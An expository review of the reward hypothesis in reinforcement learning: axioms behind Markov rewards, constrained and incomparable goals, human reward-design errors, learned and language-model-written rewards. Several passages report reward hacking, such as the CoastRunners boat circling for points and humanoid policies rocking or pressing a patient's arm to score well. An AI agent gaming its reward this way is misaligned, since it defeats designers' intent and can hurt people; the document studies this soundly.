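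The drawback is that the reward $r(t; h)$ depends on the history $h$. Suppose Alice wants Bob to bring her biscuits, and one biscuit has a utility of 3 while two have a utility of 4. Bob should then receive a reward of 3 for the first biscuit and 1 for the second, even if he sees and does the same thing both times. Whoever hands out the rewards has to remember the first biscuit and, in general, the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

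### Towards a Markov reward

The reward will be Markov only if Alice's preferences also meet a condition that limits how much they can depend on the past. Two earlier papers worked towards such a condition.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether rational preferences always fit a fixed discount factor. In the paper's main example, an agent walks beside a cliff forever, on a low, middle or high path. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back, and Pitis also assigns values to four routes that include a jump. Nothing about these values looks irrational, but no reward function on three states, one for each path, reproduces them all with a fixed discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, matching the values of the low path and the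 four jumping routes requires a reward of −3 for each step on the high path and −2 for each step on the middle one. Staying on the high path forever would then be worth −30 instead of 50, and staying on the middle path −20 instead of 0, which wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one.

How much worse it is to walk one more step before jumping determines the reward for that step, and staying on the path only repeats the step. Giving each path its own discount factor provides a second number to adjust. Pitis starts from seven axioms, including versions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four, and derives a discount factor that depends on the state and action. This factor can exceed 1, provided that rewards are still discounted in the long run. Another of the axioms, *dynamic consistency*, requires an agent to rank its plans for what follows an action in the same order before and after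 taking it. Pitis also proves that a fixed discount factor can always give the correct value for the best policy, though not for the others. The case for varying the discount therefore depends on wanting the reward to rank imperfect policies correctly, as Skalse and Abate do.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reached a similar result by adding a single axiom, *memorylessness*, to the original four. It requires that Alice's preferences about what happens next not depend on what has already happened. They prove that a reward and a positive multiplier for each transition then describe her goal, with the multiplier applying to everything afterwards. The plain undiscounted sum, where the multiplier is always 1, requires a stronger axiom called *additivity*. Additivity also lets Bob improve each part of a history separately and ignore the parts already fixed. If Alice cares only about where a history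 starts and ends, the utility simplifies further, to a number for the final state minus a number for the starting state. This would suit chess, where only the result counts, but not gymnastics, where the judges score the whole routine.

### The fifth axiom and the theorem

Bowling and colleagues generalise both of those axioms and replace the states of a known Markov environment with the agent's observations and actions. Their fifth axiom has to describe the multiplier in terms of preferences alone, so they begin by asking how Alice could compare the *sizes* of two preferences without using numbers. To say that she prefers $A$ to $B$ by as much as she prefers $C$ to $D$, she can say that she is indifferent between an even chance of $A$ or $D$ and an even chance of $B$ or $C$. By changing the odds, she can also say that one preference is half or a third as strong as another.

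The axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, uses this device to compare two futures, $A$ and $B$, with the same two futures after an extra transition $t$ at the start:

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot A) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot B) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

In terms of utilities, it becomes easier to read:

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

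Putting $t$ first multiplies the difference in value between any two futures by $\gamma(t)$, a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on $t$. For example, if $\gamma(t) = 1$ and Alice has an even chance of getting $A$ or $B$, she does not mind which of them $t$ would delay.

The Markov reward follows in one line. Let $B$ be the empty history, whose utility is 0, and write $r(t)$ for the utility of $t$ on its own. Then, for any history $h$,

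$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

This recursion is the ordinary definition of a return, except that the discount factor can vary from one transition to another. By the *Markov Reward Theorem*, Alice's preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some $r$ and $\gamma$ produce her utilities in this way. A constant $\gamma$ below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a constant 1 gives an undiscounted total, and 0 marks the end of an episode. Alice's preferences determine $\gamma$ as well as $r$ (up to its scale), so on this account the discount factor is part of the goal, whereas in Abel, Dabney and colleagues' theorems it was given as part of the environment.

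Alice's goal, in which a second biscuit is worth less than the first but clean dishes are always worth the same, satisfies the first four axioms and breaks the fifth. If one biscuit is worth 3 and two are worth 4, the recursion gives $4 = 3 + 3\gamma$, so a biscuit has a $\gamma$ of one third. That third applies to everything that comes after a biscuit. If washing the dishes has a utility of 6 on its own, washing them after bringing a biscuit adds only 2. For clean dishes to count for 6 whenever Bob washes them, $\gamma$ would have to be 1, and the second biscuit would then be worth as much as the first.

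That goal is reasonable and only needs a record of how many biscuits Bob has brought. Abel, Dabney and colleagues' two-state task breaks the fifth axiom for the same reason, since the better action on the right depends on what Bob did on the left. Bowling and colleagues allow for this in a second version of their account, where the preferences are over what Alice observes. She may see more than Bob does, including a record of the past. She uses her observations to work out the rewards and discounts, and sends Bob rewards that are already discounted. The fifth axiom therefore limits what a reward can express with a given description of events, and a richer description can remove that limit. A richer description does not so easily fix the problem when a goal breaks one of the other four axioms.

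### A goal with a constraint

Bowling and colleagues give a small example of how a familiar kind of goal can violate the independence axiom. Bob chooses L or R twice, and two reward functions score each of the four possible histories. The first reward function could represent a taxi's earnings and the second its safety margin.

| History | Total of the first reward | Total of the second reward |
|---|---|---|
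| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

Alice wants the expected first total to be as high as possible, provided the expected second total is not negative. She prefers any distribution that meets this constraint to any that violates it. The next table compares distribution $A$, an even chance of RL or RR, with distribution $B$, which is LL for certain. It then compares the two after each is mixed half and half with RR.

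| Distribution | Expected first total | Expected second total | Meets the constraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| $B$ | 1 | −1 | No |
| Half $A$, half RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half $B$, half RR | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

Alice prefers $A$ to $B$ because only $A$ meets the constraint. After the mixing, both options meet it and the one containing $B$ earns more, so her preference reverses, which independence forbids. The reversal happens because the constraint applies to an average, so the extra safety of RR can offset the danger of LL.

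The same goal also leads to a conflict over time. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Bob has to do RR (heads) or may choose between $A$ and $B$ (tails). Before the toss, Alice wants him to choose $B$ if the coin lands tails. If it does land tails and she then applies her constraint to what is still possible, she will want $A$. This violates a principle that Bowling and colleagues call *sequential consistency* in an appendix. It says that the better way to continue a history should be the same whether that history is only a possibility or has already happened. They compare Alice to a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when day 100 arrives. Independence implies sequential consistency, and they think the weaker principle is much harder to reject.

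Alice could avoid the conflict by holding Bob to the original plan, but she would then be accepting a dangerous trip because a coin *might* have landed the other way. That is hard to defend for one passenger in one taxi. It is easier for a company with thousands of taxis, because the results of so many trips will be close to the average, and the safe trips that offset the dangerous ones will actually happen.

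### Fairness

Fairness gives a stronger reason to doubt independence. Suppose Alice has one concert ticket and two children, Ann and Ben, who want it equally. She is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Ben, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. Independence rules this out, because replacing one outcome in a gamble with an equally good one cannot change the gamble's value. Replacing Ann with Ben in the coin toss means Ben gets the ticket either way, so the toss must be as good as giving it to Ben.

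A reward can still capture what Alice wants if the toss is an event in the history. "Ann gets the ticket after a toss" is then a different history from "Ann gets the ticket because Alice picked her", and the first can have a higher utility. This does not work when the randomness is inside Bob's policy and the history does not record it, as when he chooses at random between cleaning the kitchen and the bathroom.

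But if any preference that seems to violate the axioms can be made to fit them by describing the outcomes in more detail, the axioms no longer exclude anything, and the claim that every goal satisfies them becomes trivial. The extra detail also has to be something Alice cares about. In the ticket example it plausibly is, because the losing child can reasonably complain about being passed over, but has much less reason to complain after losing a toss.

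### Absolute limits

Constrained goals can also break continuity. Bowling and colleagues' example of this contains a slip. They treat RR as violating the constraint, although its second total is +1, and continuity does not fail with RR as the lowest-ranked option. Using LL as the worst option repairs the example. Let the best option be $A$ again, and let the middle option be an even chance of LR or RR, which has an expected total of 0 on both rewards and so meets the constraint. Continuity requires some mixture of $A$ and LL to be exactly as good as the middle option. But $A$ only just meets the constraint, so even a tiny chance of LL violates it and makes the mixture worse than the middle option. With no chance of LL, the mixture is just $A$, which is better than the middle option, so no mixture is exactly as good.

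If Alice holds as an absolute limit that no amount of punctuality could justify any added risk of killing a pedestrian, then for her no gamble between a fast trip and a death is exactly as good as a slow trip. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) turns this attitude into an axiom called *Safety First*, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative.

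Shakerinava and colleagues build on a theorem that Hausner published in 1954. If preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not necessarily continuity, they still have a utility, but it may be a list of numbers instead of a single number. The list with the larger first entry is better, and later entries matter only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough if Safety First holds and ordinary continuity holds among the safe outcomes. The first entry measures the probability of avoiding disaster, and the second measures everything else. In their illustration, an agent gives up a high reward because the route to it is riskier than the alternative. From a different starting point, where both routes are equally risky, the agent goes for the high reward.

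Ranked objectives like these are easier to work with than constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, a finite problem with ranked objectives always has one deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. A constrained problem may have no such policy, and its solution may require random choices. They trace the difference to the axioms, since ranked objectives violate only continuity, while constraints also violate independence.

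It is less clear how much the loss of continuity matters in practice. In a known environment with finitely many policies, a large enough penalty gives the same ranking as an absolute limit. Suppose that any two policies either carry the same risk of disaster or differ by at least 0.1 percentage points, and that their other returns never differ by more than 100. A penalty above 100,000 for disaster will then rank those policies exactly as Safety First would. But an environment with smaller differences in risk would need a larger penalty.

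Absolute limits can also make other goals almost irrelevant. Nearly everything a taxi does slightly changes the risk of a fatal crash. If the taxi puts that risk strictly first, two options will rarely be exactly tied, so punctuality will hardly ever affect its decisions. It may never leave the garage, because staying there may be safest. Most people accept a very small risk of death each time they cross a road to buy a coffee, which suggests that their limits are not absolute. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that goals which cannot be traded off may be uncommon.

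### Values that resist comparison

Completeness is less plausible when the options are very different, such as justice and mercy, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Alice may have no preference between the walk and the breakfast without finding them equally good. If she were exactly indifferent, a slightly better cup of coffee would make her prefer the breakfast. If she still has no preference after the coffee improves, the two are *incomparable* for her. Assigning each option a number cannot represent this, because if the two numbers were equal before the coffee improved, the breakfast's number would be higher afterwards.

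In 2022, Vamplew and colleagues made a broader case against single-number rewards in *Scalar reward is not enough*, a reply to Silver and colleagues. They argue that natural intelligence serves several objectives at once, and that a single number cannot account for all aspects of it. They recommend rewards with a separate component for each objective. They also argue that even if a single-number reward did produce intelligent behaviour, it would be a poor basis for general AI that shares human values, because the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour would be too great.

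The obvious reply is that Bob has to act. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Even if its reward has many components, the taxi can travel at only one speed at a time, and that speed determines the trade-off between punctuality and safety. Since the trade-off has to be made, it seems better for Alice to specify it explicitly in the reward than to leave it to an accident of the design.

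This is a good reason to settle trade-offs, but it does not prove that a sum of rewards is the right way to do it. A taxi that obeys an absolute limit or a constraint also drives at one speed. A person who can't compare two careers still ends up in one of them, so having to choose doesn't make the options comparable. This may not matter much to an engineer. Incomplete preferences can often be completed in several ways, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note, and a reward based on any of these would agree with every comparison that Alice does make. But Bob will treat the added comparisons as just as firm as her own, and he may give up a great deal of mercy for slightly more justice, at a rate she never endorsed. If the components are kept separate, Alice can at least see what he gave up and change the rate later.

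### The "three dogmas" debate

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues want researchers to abandon two dogmas, which are modelling environments in more detail than agents and treating learning as a search that stops once the agent finds a solution. They ask only for nuance about the third, the reward hypothesis. They say it does not really deserve to be called a dogma, because Sutton offered it as a hypothesis and it led to much of the field's success. Given the theorem, they advise that anyone who writes down a reward function should know that they are forcing the goal to obey five axioms, and should stay open to other ways of describing goals.

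They single out completeness and independence as the axioms to worry about. Against independence they cite a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In its usual form, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people choose the gamble on $5 million. The two options in each pair share an 89% chance of the same result, $1 million in the first pair and nothing in the second. Under independence, the shared part should make no difference, and without it the two choices are identical.

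Independence rules out only some risk-sensitive objectives, although Abel and colleagues conclude that it rules them out in general. The square-root goal satisfies independence, but subtracting a penalty for variance can violate it. With a penalty of three times the variance, Alice prefers a sure return of 1 to a sure return of 0, but she also prefers the sure 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0, which scores $0.5 - 3 \times 0.25 = -0.25$.

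Bowling and colleagues respond to evidence that people violate the axioms by separating how people behave while pursuing a goal from how the goal can be expressed. They say their theorem covers goals that can be expressed rationally. This protects the theorem but narrows the hypothesis, since Sutton's wording covered all of what we mean by goals and purposes. Someone who has thought carefully about Allais's choices and stands by them has a goal that the theorem leaves out.

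Hamidi and Deacon (2025, revised 2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, go further. They accept the theorem but argue that living things routinely break its axioms. They say that an organism's ultimate goal is to persist and reproduce, and that evolution produces many ways of doing so that can't be ranked on a common scale. They conclude that the completeness axiom fails because, for example, grass and grasshoppers both survive and there is no fact about which is better.

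This argument seems to confuse two kinds of comparison. The completeness axiom applies to the preferences of whoever holds the goal, so it doesn't require the grass or the grasshopper to rank itself against the other. Hamidi and Deacon themselves say that evolution has no purposes, so it cannot hold the incomplete preferences either.

Their argument about independence is more precise. They grant that having several drives, such as hunger and thirst, is compatible with the reward hypothesis, because a fixed formula could combine them into one number. But body temperature and blood chemistry have lethal limits, so they think a drive works more like a constraint to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers food "while keeping risk within a survival budget" has a constrained goal, which can violate independence, and its best policy may be to choose at random whether to forage,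 doing so half of the time.

Whether this follows depends on whether the budget limits the animal's *expected* risk or what actually happens to it. If it limits expected risk, the animal's goal has the same structure as the taxi's, and no Markov reward captures it. But an animal dies when its actual temperature goes too high, regardless of the average over other possible lives. That limit applies to each history, so a reward can represent it by having death end the episode, with $\gamma = 0$ and no further reward. Lethal limits are therefore not enough to make the biological case against independence, which needs evidence that animals manage their average risk in a way that no trade-off between food and death could reproduce.

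## Evidence from practice: whether people find a reward function that works

Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward function exists for any goal that satisfies the five axioms, but a designer still has to find it. Designers usually want the reward both to define the task and to help their agent learn it quickly. Two studies used the same small simulated world to examine how these aims can conflict.

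### The best reward for a limited learner

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) built a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step. After the agent drinks, its thirst has a 10% chance of returning on each later step. The agent can't eat while it is thirsty, so it has to keep going back for water. The designer cares only about the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. Singh and colleagues call this number the agent's *fitness*, by analogy with evolution.

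The obvious reward is 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step. Singh and colleagues asked instead which reward produces the highest fitness when a given agent learns from it:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the agent's whole history of learning from the reward $r$ in a randomly chosen world, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. This *optimal reward* depends on the agent as well as the goal, so a different learning method or a shorter life can change which reward is best.

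Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The agents lived for 75,000 steps and used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each state. The obvious reward did very poorly. They suspect this is because it contains no negative numbers. A small penalty on ordinary steps makes the actions an agent has already tried look worse than the untried ones, so the agent explores more.

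Allowing a penalty for hunger helped, but the best rewards also depended on thirst, which has no direct effect on fitness. In the best one, a hungry agent lost 0.04 less per step when it was not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best one that did not depend on thirst also gave a hungry agent a higher reward when it was not thirsty. If this benefit was too large, though, the agent drank so often that it neglected to eat.

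A second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes that sometimes contained food. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the agent did could raise its fitness until then. The best of 54,000 reward functions still penalised hunger slightly less when a box was half open. The agent therefore learned to open boxes while they were empty and was ready when the food appeared. An observer might call this curiosity. A longer 2010 paper by the same researchers, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that no computational feature separates such "intrinsic" rewards from ordinary ones, and that they differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to fitness.

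These results qualify Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for whatever reward it receives, so a hint about water would be of little use to an agent with unlimited experience, but it can help an agent with a short life. Drinking helps in every world the agent might face, so the hint supplies that knowledge in advance and leaves the agent to learn only where the food and water are.

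Singh and colleagues had to run agents through whole lifetimes under thousands of rewards to learn which ones worked well. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) treats the choice of an agent's internal reward as a separate design problem. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) calls the earlier results "weak mitigation" because they show only that better rewards for limited agents exist.

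### What people write by hand

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. These practitioners wrote a reward, trained an agent on it, looked at the result and adjusted the reward.

Booth and colleagues then tested 30 people from four American research universities on the hungry and thirsty world. The participants were a postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose the four reward numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents spent the most time without hunger earned a bonus. The first 12 participants worked on the 36-cell grid. They struggled, so the other 18 got a 16-cell grid.

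In this version of the world, every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward, but 97% of the participants added extra guidance to the reward they submitted.

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating its best policy and comparing that policy's performance with that of the best policy for the obvious reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the participants submitted a reward that was wrong for at least some layouts. The table compares one of these with two rewards that work.

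| State of the agent | Obvious reward | Best reward in Singh and colleagues' search | A participant's faulty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1.0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 | −0.35 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The participant who wrote the last column explained that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, that being both is worst, and that it is better to avoid thirst than hunger. This ranking of states sounds sensible, but when it is used as a reward, the best policy is to stand by the water and drink forever, earning 0.3 a step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance ($0.9^9$) of reaching it before becoming thirsty, and it loses 1 on each step when it is both hungry and thirsty.

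Booth and colleagues think this way of reasoning was the main cause of the faulty rewards. Most participants (83%) chose numbers by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The same mistake could easily occur in a larger task, where it would be harder to spot.

The error rate may not apply to professional engineers. The participants had an hour, and anyone who had taken a course in reinforcement learning counted as an expert. The check also used each participant's own discount factor, which may have caused some of the failures, rather than the four numbers. But the participants also had an advantage that real designers often lack, because they knew exactly how success would be measured.

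A reward function chosen by trial and error with one learner may also fail with another. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well Q-learning performed with them, then changed the learning rate and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.11, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, but these are harder to interpret because a new discount factor can change which policy is best. With one reward function, one deep-learning algorithm scored about 232,000 and another scored 107.

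The participants' own choices had the same weakness. Twenty-two of them tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a test of 107 rewards written by participants, the obvious reward came first for two of the four algorithms, although it had done very poorly with Singh and colleagues' agents. Whether a hint is worth adding therefore depends on the learner, and a designer who tests a reward with only one learner can't tell whether the reward is good or only suits that learner.

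### Rewards in published driving research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues looked for similar faults in published work. They reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so Knox and colleagues had to ask the other papers' authors for the missing details.

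The simplest test by Knox and colleagues compares two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other, it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions they could test gave the crash a higher return.

A second test uses the continuity axiom to measure how much risk a reward function tolerates. It finds the gamble between a crash and a successful trip that is exactly as good as staying parked. Suppose that a successful 10-kilometre trip has a return of 10, a crash −90 and a parked car 0. The gamble is as good as parking when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

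$$10p - 90(1-p) = 0$$

This gives $p = 0.9$, or nine successful trips for each crash. Including the half-trip before the crash, the car would cover 95 kilometres per collision. An agent that crashed slightly less often would earn more reward by driving than by staying at home.

Knox and colleagues made this calculation for all nine reward functions. None required the car to drive more safely than a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest allowed a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as they estimated such a driver would. One of the nine came from a paper about a racing video game, where crashes matter less.

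A designer might be this lenient because, if the penalty for collisions is too large, an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the definition of good driving should not depend on the agent's current skill. They suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the agent improves.

Few of the designers had separated the goal from rules of thumb for reaching it. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used rewards for following rules of thumb, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. None of the eight closely studied papers that used such extra rewards distinguished them from the goal or discussed whether they changed the best policy, although methods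 of reward shaping that leave the best policy unchanged already existed. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

A designer may notice a fault only when an agent exploits it. In the best-known case, reported in 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, yet it scored higher than human players.

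Scores that researchers use today have similar gaps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested agents on several sets of simulated robot tasks, each with a *reference reward* written by the people who made the tasks. On HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot has tasks such as walking and crawling, nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward. Two human raters judged the movement unnatural in all nine.

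The researchers also wrote two controllers by hand, because the trained policies might have been just odd versions of walking. One controller hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies. Since a robot can score well by rocking in place, the reward does not measure what its designers meant it to. These results are stronger evidence than the ratings, which came from only two people, both researchers on the study.

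In another task, a robot scratches a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the reference reward even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. A separate reward that represents the patient's preferences gave the same policy a poor score, so the information needed to reject it was available, but the reference reward didn't include it.

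One way to limit such damage is to have the agent treat its reward as incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind. The agent uses the written reward as evidence to infer which goals would have led the designer to write it for those situations. In an unfamiliar setting, such as a new kind of terrain, these goals may favor different plans, and the agent then chooses a cautious one.

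Booth and colleagues' study partly supports this approach, because many participants wrote rewards that worked in easy layouts and failed in hard ones. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easiest layouts. An agent that assumed those five were right for the situations their designers had in mind would draw the wrong conclusions.

### Learning the reward from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two behaviours is better than to write a formula for good behaviour. *Reward learning* makes use of this. A person watches two clips of a robot, or reads two answers from a language model, and picks the better one. After many such choices, a program fits a reward function to them, usually by assuming that the probability of choosing A over B depends on the difference between their returns:

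$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_A - G_B)}}$$

If the returns are equal, each option has a 50% chance. If A's return is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance, and if it is higher by 3, A has a 95% chance.

The designer no longer has to choose the numbers, but the method still relies on prior knowledge. Someone decides which behaviours people will compare. The fitted model has to extend their judgements to behaviours nobody has compared, and for language models it usually starts from a base model that has already learned a great deal from human writing. The formula assumes that every option has a place on one scale, so it assigns numbers even to options that people find incomparable.

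A learned reward may also be accurate on the behaviours people have compared and still result in an agent that behaves badly. Suppose one kind of behaviour makes up one in every 10,000 test clips, and the learned reward overrates it by 100. This adds only 0.01 to the average error, so the learned reward still looks accurate. But an agent trained to maximise it may produce the overrated behaviour every time.

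*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) shows mathematically that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a policy close to the best one. But for any fixed level of error, some sets of test data allow the policy to be much worse, mainly because training moves the agent towards behaviour that was rare in the data. A designer who knows only the average error therefore cannot tell whether the reward is safe to maximise.

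Comparisons can also test a hand-written reward. In 2021, Knox and colleagues said they had found no research on how to measure whether a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes such a measure, which compares a person's ranking of behaviours with the reward's ranking. The paper warns that the result can mislead if people's stated preferences differ from what they really think. The result also depends on which behaviours are ranked. The measure would catch the agent that drinks for ever only if somebody thought to include that behaviour.

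### Rewards written by language models

A reward function is usually a short computer program, so a language model can write one. Eureka, which Ma and colleagues presented in 2024, gives a model a description of the task and information about the simulated environment, often its source code, but not the reference reward. The model proposes several reward functions, and the system trains a separate agent on each. It keeps the reward whose agent did best, gives the model a record of how the value of each part changed during training, and prompts it for an improved version.

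In one round recorded in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, Eureka wrote eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button, all of them valid programs. After a million steps of training, the agent with the best reward succeeded in 89% of its attempts, and the agent with the worst never succeeded. The model's knowledge of programming and robots was enough to produce plausible rewards, but finding out which ones worked required training agents on them.

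The study compared six methods of this kind with equal training budgets. A method called REvolve did best on three of the four sets of tasks, and the others performed similarly to one another. The researchers also tested 30 design choices, drawn from earlier methods or their own ideas, and only four clearly helped. Further rounds of revision brought diminishing returns, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the models mainly adjusted the weights.

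According to the study, rewards written by language models usually train agents far better than handwritten ones. This is good evidence that machines can take over much of the trial and error, but weaker evidence that they can work out what a designer wants, because most of the methods choose between rewards using a score that somebody has already written. They are solving Singh and colleagues' problem, in which the score $F$ is known and the reward $r$ is not. If $F$ also rewards hopping backwards, a better search will not correct it, and the researchers expect stronger methods to widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour.

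Some methods don't use the benchmark score. RDA, published in 2026, uses a model that can interpret images to rate how much of the task the robot has completed. The researchers improved RDA by testing 24 variations on four tasks. Over all 21 tasks, the improved version outranked every earlier method except REvolve without using that score.

The judge then becomes the weak point. On Meta-World, a set of tasks for robot arms, human ratings of task completion correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark score. The correlation was only 0.36 on the assistive tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, partly because a video does not show how hard a robot is pressing. The researchers think models will have the same difficulty, and advise designers to give them the relevant measurements as well as the pictures.

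### Rubrics for work with no automatic check

No automatic check can judge most medical advice or essays. A *rubric* divides the judgement into smaller questions. For an answer about chest pain, an expert might give 5 points for telling the patient to seek emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for clear language. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the share of points earned becomes the reward. An answer that meets the first and last items earns a reward of 0.7.

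This uses two kinds of prior knowledge. The expert knows what a good answer contains, and the judging model has to recognise that content in unfamiliar wording. The items make the standard easier to inspect, but the total is still a weighted sum, so an answer that omits the emergency advice can earn half the points. A designer who considers that advice essential has to add a rule that sets the reward to 0 when it is missing.

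RDA does something similar for robots by breaking a task into parts and giving feedback on each. The resulting reward is only as good as the evidence the judge receives. In the 2026 study, a model rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome that mattered. People noticed the problem when they watched the clips, and the researchers had to make new ones. The researchers also found inaccurate task descriptions, which would mislead even a judge with a perfect view.

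### How people's own goals are structured

Designers might find suitable rewards more easily if they wrote them in a form closer to the way people think about goals. In *Goals as reward-producing programs* (2025), Davidson and colleagues asked people to invent single-player games with scoring rules, then translated the games into programs that calculate the score from a record of play. One such game might award a point for each ball thrown from beside the desk that lands in a bin without bouncing.

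Such a score depends on where the player stood and what the ball touched on the way, and the program tracks these events itself, much as state augmentation does. Programmers can also reuse parts of the program. Moving the starting point to the doorway requires changing only one condition, whereas a table of rewards might need new numbers throughout.

The study is evidence that people can invent detailed goals that a computer can score. It doesn't show that most human goals can be scored this way, because the participants had to make up games with scores. They were not asked to write a scoring rule for a goal like being a good friend, which has no obvious one.

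Abel and Ho discuss the structure of goals more generally and present no new data. They emphasise that people combine goals with each other and with what they know. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury can form the goal of running it without injury, and will change the training plan after learning that stretching helps. Behaviours are harder to combine. Suppose a rat knows two good routes to a large cheese, one passing a small blue cheese on the left and the other passing a small pink cheese on the right. Averaging the two routes may take it down the middle, past neither small cheese. To collect all three cheeses, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route.

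They also point out that two goals can recommend nearly the same behaviour but differ in how useful they are. For example, "cook at home more" is an easier place to start planning than "eat out less", because a person can think of one dish to cook instead of all the restaurants to avoid. This resembles the difference between the obvious reward and the best reward for a limited agent.

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that a goal also determines which facts a person keeps track of. They support this theory by reviewing earlier work. In their example, someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as the same. Once that person also wants coffee on the way, the routes that pass a café become a separate category. Designers of artificial agents usually choose the state description in advance, so they may leave out information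 the goal requires, such as whether a route passes a café.

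## The argument that one reward in a rich world produces intelligence

Designers usually want a particular behaviour from an agent, and a small fault in the reward can spoil it. Silver and colleagues instead ask what could make an agent intelligent. They argue that maximising one simple reward could produce intelligence, and that the choice of reward may matter little if the agent's world is rich enough.

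### A squirrel, a kitchen robot and a pebble collector

Silver and colleagues imagine a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To stay fed in a real wood, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, choose places to bury them and remember those places. It also has to mislead rivals that might raid its stores. The squirrel needs to see, plan and remember in order to eat, even though it isn't rewarded directly for any of these abilities.

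"Reward is enough" gives the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might measure by inspecting the kitchen from time to time. The robot must tell clean plates from dirty ones and handle both. The paper argues that it also needs language, so it can learn from conversation that a mess is coming, and enough social skill to encourage young children to make less mess.

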